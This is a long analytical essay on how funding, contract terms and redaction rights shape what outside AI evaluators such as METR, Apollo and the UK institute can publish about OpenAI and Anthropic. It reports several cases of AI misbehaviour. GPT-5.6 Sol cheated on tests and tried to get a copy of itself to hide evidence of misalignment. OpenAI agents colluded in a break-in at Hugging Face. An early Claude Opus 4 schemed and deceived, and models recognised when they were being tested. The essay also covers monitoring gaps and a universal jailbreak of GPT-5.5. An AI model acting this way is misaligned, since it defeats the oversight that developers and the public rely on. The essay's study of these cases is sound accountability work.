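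The American government's interest in AI companies could become more direct. Senior officials have reportedly discussed the government acquiring shares in major AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has reportedly floated giving it some. The earlier calculation showed that a donor's shares would put little pressure on an evaluator, but a government that owned shares in OpenAI could also hire and fire the head of the center that tests OpenAI's models. According to the same report, the National Security Agency already uses Anthropic's Mythos for offensive hacking, so part of the government is also a customer.

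Developers can also lobby over their evaluator's budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US center more money and support. This helps the center today, but a company with that much political influence could later argue for cuts.

### Public contracts for private evaluators

Governments fund private evaluators through grants, such as the British institute's support for METR, and by paying for specific work, such as Apollo's deception tests for the institute and METR's advice to the European AI Office. METR lists no American agency among its funders, although it belongs to a consortium that NIST set up around the US center's predecessor.

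These sums are modest. The British institute has more than £15 million for grants, which it says are for research into solutions, so evaluators probably get only part of it. Even the full £15 million would be much less than METR raised in 2026.

A public contract can still protect an evaluator from developers. Apollo didn't need a developer's permission to build deception tests for the institute, and no developer could have punished it by canceling that work. In the earlier savings example, if public contracts cut the developer's share of the evaluator's income from 90% to 50%, the evaluator could operate eight months longer after losing that developer.

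An evaluator that relies on government contracts has to please the government. The government may be a better client than a developer, because it usually wants to know what a model can do and gains little from a flattering answer. But its interests can change with an election or a new minister. An evaluator that specialized in risks the next government thought unimportant could lose its contracts even if no one objected to its work.

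### Does tax funding make an evaluator independent?

Taxes fund both the British and American government evaluators, and neither charges developers. In late 2026 the British evaluator was publishing warnings and the American one had stopped publishing, so the source of their funding can't explain the difference. The main reason seems to be that Burnham wanted the public to hear about the risks, while Trump's administration wanted to control that information.

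British law doesn't guarantee that this will last. The institute is a directorate of a government department, so a future minister could restrict its reports without a change in the law. Britain has committed to funding it long term, but that doesn't protect its right to publish. The American draft bill would have given the center a formal basis in law, which might have made it harder for a president to rearrange. A fixed term for the head and a legal duty to publish would address the center's problems in 2026 more directly.

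Car safety shows that a government can do this kind of work openly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the executive branch, crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. But it can test a car that is already on sale without the manufacturer's cooperation, and the public expects to see the results. AI evaluators can test a model without the developer's cooperation only after its release, when the developer has already decided that it is safe enough to sell.

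## Which contract terms decide whether a finding can be published?

An evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation has to accept the developer's terms, and those terms can keep a finding private whoever pays for the work. METR took no fee for its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its summary opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post (METR, 2026). Five months later OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research, which generally charges developers, could publish its own conclusions and say what it had been unable to check. In these two cases, the evaluator that refuses fees had less freedom to publish.

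### Approval, redaction and missing evidence

A right of approval lets a developer stop a whole report, while a right of redaction lets it remove particular passages. Advance notice is the least restrictive arrangement, because the developer can read a draft and point out mistakes but can't block any of it. Under any of these arrangements, an evaluator could truthfully say that it wrote the report itself.

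A contract that lets the developer redact confidential information sets almost no limit on redaction, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns inside the company is confidential. Some redactions are justified, since a report on a monitoring system could help attackers evade it and details of a training method could help a rival. Suppose an evaluator writes that a monitor missed 40 of 100 planted attacks because it never checked file transfers. The developer can reasonably ask to remove the reason until it has fixed the gap. If it also removes the number, readers may learn only that the monitor has weaknesses, which is true of every monitor.

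An evaluator can limit this damage if it is free to say what is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. It discourages heavy redaction, because readers learn that a report was redacted and can trust it less. Apollo's public complaint about its access in December suggests it intends to use this freedom.

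METR and Redwood Research had no such right in an earlier pilot at OpenAI, which ran from July 21 to August 11, 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. They did publish that they had found new vulnerabilities, so the public learned the main finding but not the details.

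A developer may also want time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. On September 22, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors' work, which included such a delay (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for security flaws, because attackers could exploit a flaw published before it is fixed. It makes less sense for a finding that a company's safety argument is weak, because attackers can't exploit a weak argument. Without a fixed deadline for publication, the developer could release the model before customers and regulators learned of the problem.

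Confidentiality can also restrict what evaluators say outside their reports. Under METR's policy as of February 2026, staff should use only public information when commenting on a developer. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but they should leave sweeping claims, such as that a task is far beyond every company's models, to METR's official statements. METR's researchers may know a great deal about how the companies compare that they can't casually share.

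### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried to negotiate better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in May 2026. It examined the companies between February 16 and March 16. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing.

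METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR said in its announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, that the companies "had no editorial control". They received a draft one week before publication for notice, not approval. After they commented, METR made minor edits to correct errors or add information.

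METR gained independence because a company that disliked its conclusions could not stop it from publishing them. Companies could still weaken the published evidence, because METR let them redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details disappeared without a note. It stated that, apart from the redactions it flagged, nothing important to its conclusions was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment on this.

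The weakest term let a company withdraw without public disclosure at any point until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before seeking that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's opinion of it and then withdraw. The public report names four participants, but readers can't tell from it whether a fifth joined and left.

Silent exits can badly distort the overall results. Suppose ten companies join a similar exercise and three have a serious problem. If two of those three leave after reading their private reports, the public report will cover eight companies and find a serious problem at one. Even if every sentence in the report is accurate, readers will think the rate is 12.5%, when it was 30% among the companies that joined.

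METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected both the silent exit option it offered and smaller decisions. It had "a relatively high bar for what redactions we pushed back on", and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It also wrote, "In some cases we refrained from making an unflattering claim", and said these claims were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

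A reader commenting on METR's post took it to mean that METR had dropped unflattering claims to preserve relationships, and concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR's explanation was narrower. It covered only weak, irrelevant claims, which a careful author would drop no matter whom they were about. Readers can't tell whether METR's choices were biased, because it didn't say whether it dropped weak flattering claims just as readily.

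The public probably lost more from the decision to avoid comparisons. If a report shows that one company's monitoring is much worse than its rivals', the company has a reason to improve it before customers or regulators ask. A report that describes all four companies together puts less pressure on the worst of them. But METR might not have persuaded four competitors to take part if it had planned to rank them.

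METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. Its later agreements with OpenAI were no better.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the public received | OpenAI's control over it | Could METR disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Full report | Approved use of its non-public information, but not the report | Yes |
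| GPT-5.6 Sol test, June | Summary of the test | Reviewed and approved the post | Not stated |
| Monitoring pilot with Redwood, published in October | Broad summary | Could redact sensitive information | Not independently |

The agreements covered different work, which may explain some of the variation. A report on four companies can include a confidential fact without revealing which company it came from, which isn't possible in a report on OpenAI's monitoring system. Still, METR had the same funding and much the same reputation in all three cases, and refusing fees did not secure it a standard right to publish.

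### The pledges of September 2026

On September 12, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed embedded evaluators as the first of three steps, followed by industry coordination on the pace of development and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and pledged to give evaluators employee-level access. According to thezvi, Sam Altman pledged that day that OpenAI would do the same.

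These pledges covered access but not publication. Employees see a great deal of confidential information but can publish almost none of it, and an evaluator with only an employee's rights would face the same limits. Anthropic's agreement with METR is valuable mainly because it also lets METR publish its conclusions without the company's approval, though Anthropic later redacted much of the evidence in one assessment.

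The White House accord of September 29 was more modest. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro quoted OpenAI as saying it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could satisfy that promise by giving an auditor selected documents for a week, which is not employee-like access.

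When OpenAI announced its embedded assessors on November 16, it said they supported its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. thezvi took this as a sign that the company was retreating to the accord's weaker commitments, though he hoped he was wrong. An omission from a blog post is weak evidence of a company's intentions, and the agreements themselves are more informative.

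### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, many of which thezvi quotes in full, with the evaluators' own announcements.

| | Length | Scope | What OpenAI can redact or block | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with six staff | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Two reports, including questions Apollo couldn't assess | Undisclosed; Apollo generally charges |
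| METR | Not stated | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a monitoring assessment is still under discussion | Confidential information | Findings, after redaction | None, under METR's general policy |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | One report, under Transluce's editorial control | None; OpenAI covers computing |
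| Goodfire | Not stated | Monitoring training runs, debugging and improving alignment | Confidential information | Findings as the work progresses | Undisclosed |

(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful actions.)

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to conceal data merely because the data might make it look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is hard to enforce because almost any embarrassing record from inside an AI company also contains intellectual property, which OpenAI could cite as its reason for withholding the record whatever its actual motive. Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions, which gives readers some protection.

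Under another term, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would ask OpenAI to confirm this and look for logs showing the gap. If OpenAI declined and Apollo couldn't access the logs, readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but probably not what.

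The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee can be mistaken and a report shouldn't present unverified remarks as fact. But journalists and investigators handle this problem by checking with a second source, which Apollo will find difficult. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, Boise State Public Radio reported. An employee worried about retaliation is unlikely to speak on those terms.

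Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it will have access to at least one such model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception by that model, it would have to leave the finding out of the public report. This is a serious gap, given Apollo's warning about the risks of internal use.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, however, will receive a complete, unredacted version. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. An unfavorable finding will therefore reach people with some authority over the company. But the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in the company's success as well as a duty to oversee it.

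OpenAI chose the training run, but METR will set its own priorities within it and decide which searches and experiments to try. METR can sample checkpoints, records of the model's behavior in training and testing, and the logs of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. This freedom should make it harder for OpenAI to steer METR away from a particular problem within the run, but METR can't follow a lead into another model or an earlier incident.

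Goodfire's agreement covers publication in the least detail, which fits a project meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thought the project looked a lot like contract work. The resemblance is a problem because OpenAI listed Goodfire among its independent assessors.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but several people who know OpenAI's safety work well think the company did not provide it. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". In his last week at the company, Mikita Balesni watched outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already made the promise, and he wrote that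 nobody had a good answer.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx asked what it would mean to be an employee who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers. These limits matter most for problems that no evaluator thought to ask about. She said interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots."

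thezvi raised a different objection, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. More access wouldn't solve this unless the scope changed too. Apollo could see every record of its chosen models and still have no mandate to report that a manager had skipped a required review.

OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that it was giving them "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. According to CNA, developers also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals.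 This is a real concern when an evaluator works with several developers.

The critics are right about the gap between the pledge and the agreements. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and a six-week visit is far from continuous oversight. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the scope of METR's work extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were reasonable if they were a first step. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would have broader access and cover how test results influence decisions to release models. Whether that assessment happens will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than its November announcement.

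The critics pay less attention to the publication terms, which are an improvement in at least one respect. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions, whereas METR could not independently disclose redactions in its summer pilot. An evaluator with a narrow scope and this right may be more useful to the public than one with an employee's access but no permission to describe what it saw.

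OpenAI's October dismissals make the agreements harder to judge. The three people it fired, including Korbak and Balesni, had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and the reason for the firings is still disputed. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings showed the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral in the dispute.

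The fear of speaking that Balesni described could limit what Apollo learns from OpenAI employees. Apollo's contract could reduce that fear, for example by barring OpenAI from disciplining approved employees for answering an evaluator's questions honestly. None of the announcements mentions such a term.

### Toward shared standards

With no common rules, each evaluator has to negotiate its own terms. AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, is the closest thing to a shared standard. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. Because AEF-1 relies largely on disclosure, it is most useful when the contract lets the evaluator answer its questions fully. An evaluator that wants to follow AEF-1 should therefore agree before signing on what it may disclose.

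Other organizations have drafted their own proposals. Apollo's "Principles for Embedded Evaluations", published on September 30, is a framework built around assessments that are "claim-based" and publicly reported. In a claim-based assessment, the evaluator tests specific statements about safety. Apollo will test four at OpenAI:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
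- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

This approach makes it harder to hide a bad result behind vague wording, because readers know in advance what the evaluator set out to check. If a developer writes the claims, though, it can choose easy ones. At OpenAI the claims seem to have come from Apollo, which published a post about four claims that "every safety case must make" on October 1, more than six weeks before the pilot was announced. (A safety case is a developer's argument that its system is safe enough.)

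METR prefers a wider search, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers three subjects: alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research. For alignment, METR wants evaluators to analyze a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse behavior. For control, they would study whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected. An open search can find problems that nobody had stated as a claim, but it needs much broader access, and OpenAI's November agreement gave METR less access than METR had proposed.

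The two methods would work well together. A developer could defend a fixed list of claims every year, while a second evaluator looked for anything the list missed. OpenAI's pilots come close to this, with Apollo testing claims and METR searching one training run.

Evaluators can make it harder for a company to withdraw unnoticed, without waiting for a standard, by announcing who is taking part by the time work starts. Transluce published its conditions on November 13, weeks before its staff were due to start work, so if OpenAI ended the project early, people would notice and could ask why. METR let companies in its spring pilot leave without the public knowing. It could prevent this next time by naming the participants on the first day.

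## Which evaluators have published unfavorable findings?

METR, which takes no fees from developers, appears to have the longest public record of unfavorable findings. Apollo Research, which generally charges developers, and the taxpayer-funded UK AI Security Institute have also reported serious problems with leading models. An evaluator can therefore take developers' money and still criticize them. It is harder to tell whether refusing the money makes criticism more likely, because these groups did different work under different terms and may not have published all their conclusions.

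METR lists ten assessments between October 2025 and early November 2026 that each covered one developer's models, safeguards or arguments, not counting its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. At least five included findings the developer would probably have preferred to keep private. In two of these, METR described new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In the others, it criticized Anthropic's February risk report, reported cheating by an OpenAI model, and found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's research was speeding up. The rest of the ten include a 2025 review in which METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage its work.

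### GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreliable score

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the model's unedited chains of thought. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested using the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods instead of doing the task. In one case the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

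The score depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long, informative tasks, so the middle estimate has a very wide range. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

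A low score could have helped OpenAI reassure regulators, and a high one could have helped it impress customers, but METR reported neither. METR's overall judgment was still mild. It believed that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of existing models, and that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because its own measurement was unreliable, METR based this belief on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

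METR also disclosed that the model had concealed misbehavior. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents and that the company had reported them. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer such problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible, but it means that a report of bad behavior isn't always bad news about the developer, because a company that monitors its models closely and tells its evaluator what it finds can look worse than one that does neither.

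METR itself published the result, without a fee, after OpenAI approved the post. In a footnote, METR explained that the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It did not call for OpenAI to delay or change the model.

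### The Hugging Face break-in

On August 26, METR published a report on OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and harmed the company. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

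METR took no payment for the work, and Redwood Research, which also took part, relies largely on grants. OpenAI published its own report the same day, according to Fortune.

OpenAI could not have kept the whole incident private, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's report is therefore weaker evidence of what a developer will allow outsiders to publish than a report on a problem that only the developer knew about would be. METR's report did add a great deal that Hugging Face could not have seen, such as the agents' reasoning and how they worked together.

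On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the incident and similar patterns across the industry. OpenAI later fired three employees who had been closely involved with the investigation, for reasons that are disputed. It then invited METR back for the narrower November assessment.

### Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best series for studying how an evaluator that charges no fee treats one developer over time. The reviews became more critical as METR learned more.

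In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work inside the company, and found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (METR, 2026). For the review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

The May review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, citing a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

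METR's larger objection was to the structure of Anthropic's argument, which focused on whether a model could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had more evidence than Anthropic had used, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. If METR had relied only on the February report, it would probably have disagreed. METR set out the faults and explained that its agreement rested on other evidence. To please Anthropic, it could truthfully have written a short review that began with the agreement and mentioned the survey in passing.

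In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report and tried to mark any conclusions that relied on non-public evidence. But it advised readers to use the original review, which assessed the report Anthropic had actually submitted. With only the updated review, outsiders would have seen criticism of a draft already improved by METR's comments, and the first version would have looked better than it was.

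### The redacted assessment of November

In May, METR accused Anthropic of overlooking a possibility that became METR's main finding six months later. METR staff studied the pace of research inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, although METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, and Anthropic staff said they used the models mainly as assistants.

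In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

METR's headline figure, a benchmark estimate of a 1.9-times speedup, was only moderately awkward for Anthropic, which had already reported 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR's review of the August risk report, published at the same time, was more unwelcome. After seeing both the private and public versions, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,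 research group says*. Establishing this required access to both the private report and the company's data.

Outside the report, Ajeya Cotra of METR also wrote that, in her own reading, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Her comment appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An evaluator's employees can sometimes speak more directly than the evaluator does in a jointly agreed text, though they are bound by the same confidentiality.

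METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could still disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material.

There are two reasons to believe METR anyway. It had already criticized Anthropic in public that year, so it was not simply repeating the company's account. It also seems to have been surprised by the answer, which makes it less likely that it looked only for evidence that suited it. thezvi wrote that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. However, METR disclosed disagreement and uncertainty within its team, according to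 Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and outsiders can't judge which side had the better case.

Anthropic did not dispute the findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, ETV Bharat reported. "We redacted a lot," he conceded, which made it harder for others to check METR's work. He justified the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that they could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a serious safety argument, but the same passage can be both dangerous and commercially valuable, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic would have removed for safety alone.

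McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy. That would answer Cotra's point only if Anthropic released enough data for someone else to check how it interpreted the threshold. thezvi supported a stronger proposal from the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress subpoena the company.

### Apollo's advice against a release

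Apollo Research, which generally charges for its evaluations, gave the most drastic published advice. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had tested an early version of the model and advised against releasing it, either publicly or within Anthropic, because it schemed and deceived so often. METR's criticisms of GPT-5.6 Sol and of Anthropic's risk reports were much milder.

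Anthropic attributed Apollo's findings largely to the early version's excessive obedience to harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text that sets up a model before a user's first message. In many of its tests, Apollo used this prompt to tell the model to pursue a goal no matter what. Anthropic wrote that it had since dealt with the problem, and it released a later version of the model. Its evidence that the released version behaved better came from its own tests.

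It is unclear whether Anthropic paid Apollo for this work, so the case isn't firm evidence about evaluators that developers pay. A fee is plausible, but Apollo was still a nonprofit funded partly by grants, and its published policy of generally charging fees dates from six months later.

The public learned of the advice because Anthropic included it in the system card. By then Anthropic could add that it had fixed the problem, and it no longer meant to sell the version the advice concerned. Including the advice would have been much more embarrassing if Anthropic had rejected it and released the early version. System cards will therefore tend to contain the unfavorable findings that developers have already acted on. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this one, but nobody can infer from it how a developer would treat advice it meant to ignore.

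### Apollo's work with OpenAI, and a refusal to conclude

In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a joint study of training intended to stop models from scheming. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to consider a short set of rules against covert behavior before acting. They then ran a wide range of tests and counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information.

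| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

These numbers reflect well on OpenAI, but the study also reported unfavorable results. A few serious failures remained after the training. The trained models were also more likely to recognize that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert behavior. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, when a model has no sign that it is being tested.

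Whether OpenAI paid Apollo is again unclear. Apollo was also helping to develop the method it was testing, so unlike an outside assessor, it had some reason to want the method to work even if it received no fee. The warning about test recognition counts in Apollo's favor, since it weakened the main result of a project with Apollo's name on it.

In early 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to test. Apollo found no flagrant misalignment in its preliminary work and could have reported only that. Instead, it declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long. Anthropic therefore told readers of its system card not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

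Apollo's refusal to draw a conclusion was mildly unfavorable to Anthropic, which lost a reassurance it might otherwise have had, but the refusal did not stop the release. Neither company has made clear what Anthropic paid, if anything, or whether the fee depended on delivering a report, so the cost to Apollo is unknown. Apollo bans pay that depends on the outcome, but the ban would have protected it only if declining to conclude counts as an outcome.

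Other evaluators with commercial ties have a mixed record of publishing unfavorable findings. Epoch AI published a low score for OpenAI's o3 on a benchmark OpenAI had commissioned. When models broke out of Irregular's tests, the public learned of it from Irregular's client, Anthropic.

### The British institute and GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided for the test, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. The Decoder reported that the experts developed it in six hours.

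OpenAI responded by updating its safeguards several times. The institute tried to test the final version but could not determine whether it worked because the version it had was misconfigured. The public therefore learned that the original safeguards had failed, but not whether the replacements were better. In its system card, OpenAI described GPT-5.5's safeguards as its "strongest set of safeguards to date". That claim only compares them with OpenAI's earlier safeguards, so it could be true even if the institute's technique still worked.

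No developer paid for this finding, and the institute published it itself. But it depended on OpenAI for a working configuration of the final version, much as METR depends on developers for their internal records. Legal power to require a retest before release would have helped it more than a larger budget.

The institute wrote in *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, so the finding is less unusual than it sounds. But for some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to break the safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Buyers and regulators comparing models should therefore look at the hours of expert work required, not at whether the institute eventually succeeded.

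### Comparing evaluators by who pays

In the table, "unclear" for the Apollo cases means that Apollo generally charges developers but that it is not established whether they paid for that particular work.

| Evaluator and subject | Did the developer pay? | Who published the finding | What the developer did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests | No | METR, after OpenAI's approval | METR asked for no delay or change |
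| METR: Hugging Face break-in | No | METR | Published its own report; later invited METR back on narrower terms |
| METR: weak argument in Anthropic's February report | No | METR | Gave METR much deeper access |
| METR: Anthropic's public August report understated acceleration | No | METR, without most of the key evidence | Accepted many conclusions; promised its own analysis |
| Apollo: advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4 | Unclear | Anthropic | Released a later version after further work |
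| Apollo: limits of anti-scheming training | Unclear | Apollo and OpenAI jointly | Later chose Apollo for an embedded pilot |
| Apollo: no conclusion on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unclear | Anthropic and Apollo | Released the model |
| UK institute: jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | No, taxpayers did | UK institute | Updated the safeguards; final version unverified |

A simple count of unfavorable findings would put METR ahead of Apollo, partly because of how METR publishes. METR usually releases its own post or report, while some of Apollo's findings have appeared as a few paragraphs in developers' system cards that run to hundreds of pages. A search for evaluators' reports would therefore find more of METR's criticism even if both groups had criticized developers equally often.

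Evaluators also examine different things. People who attack safeguards nearly always break something eventually, so the British institute didn't need unusual courage to report a problem with every model. A reviewer of a developer's argument may honestly find it sound. Apollo's tests of deception fall somewhere between the two. The number of unfavorable findings therefore reflects the kind of work an evaluator does as much as its willingness to criticize.

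The severity of findings doesn't follow funding either. Apollo's advice not to release Claude Opus 4 was stronger than anything METR wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's finding that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration may matter more in the long run, because it concerned what the company had told the public. Apollo's finding required a good test of a single model. METR's required about 11 weeks of access to internal data, and Apollo could not have made that finding with the access it had to Claude Opus 4.

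METR and Apollo both did work on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, which makes it the closest case to a fair comparison of paid and unpaid evaluators. METR, which was unpaid, reviewed Anthropic's argument and found the evidence generally clear. Apollo, which usually charges, declined to give an assessment. One might expect the reverse if fees made evaluators eager to reassure, but the two groups had different tasks. METR was judging a long document and had its questions answered, while Apollo was testing a model that often noticed the tests. Either group might have reached the other's conclusion if they had swapped tasks.

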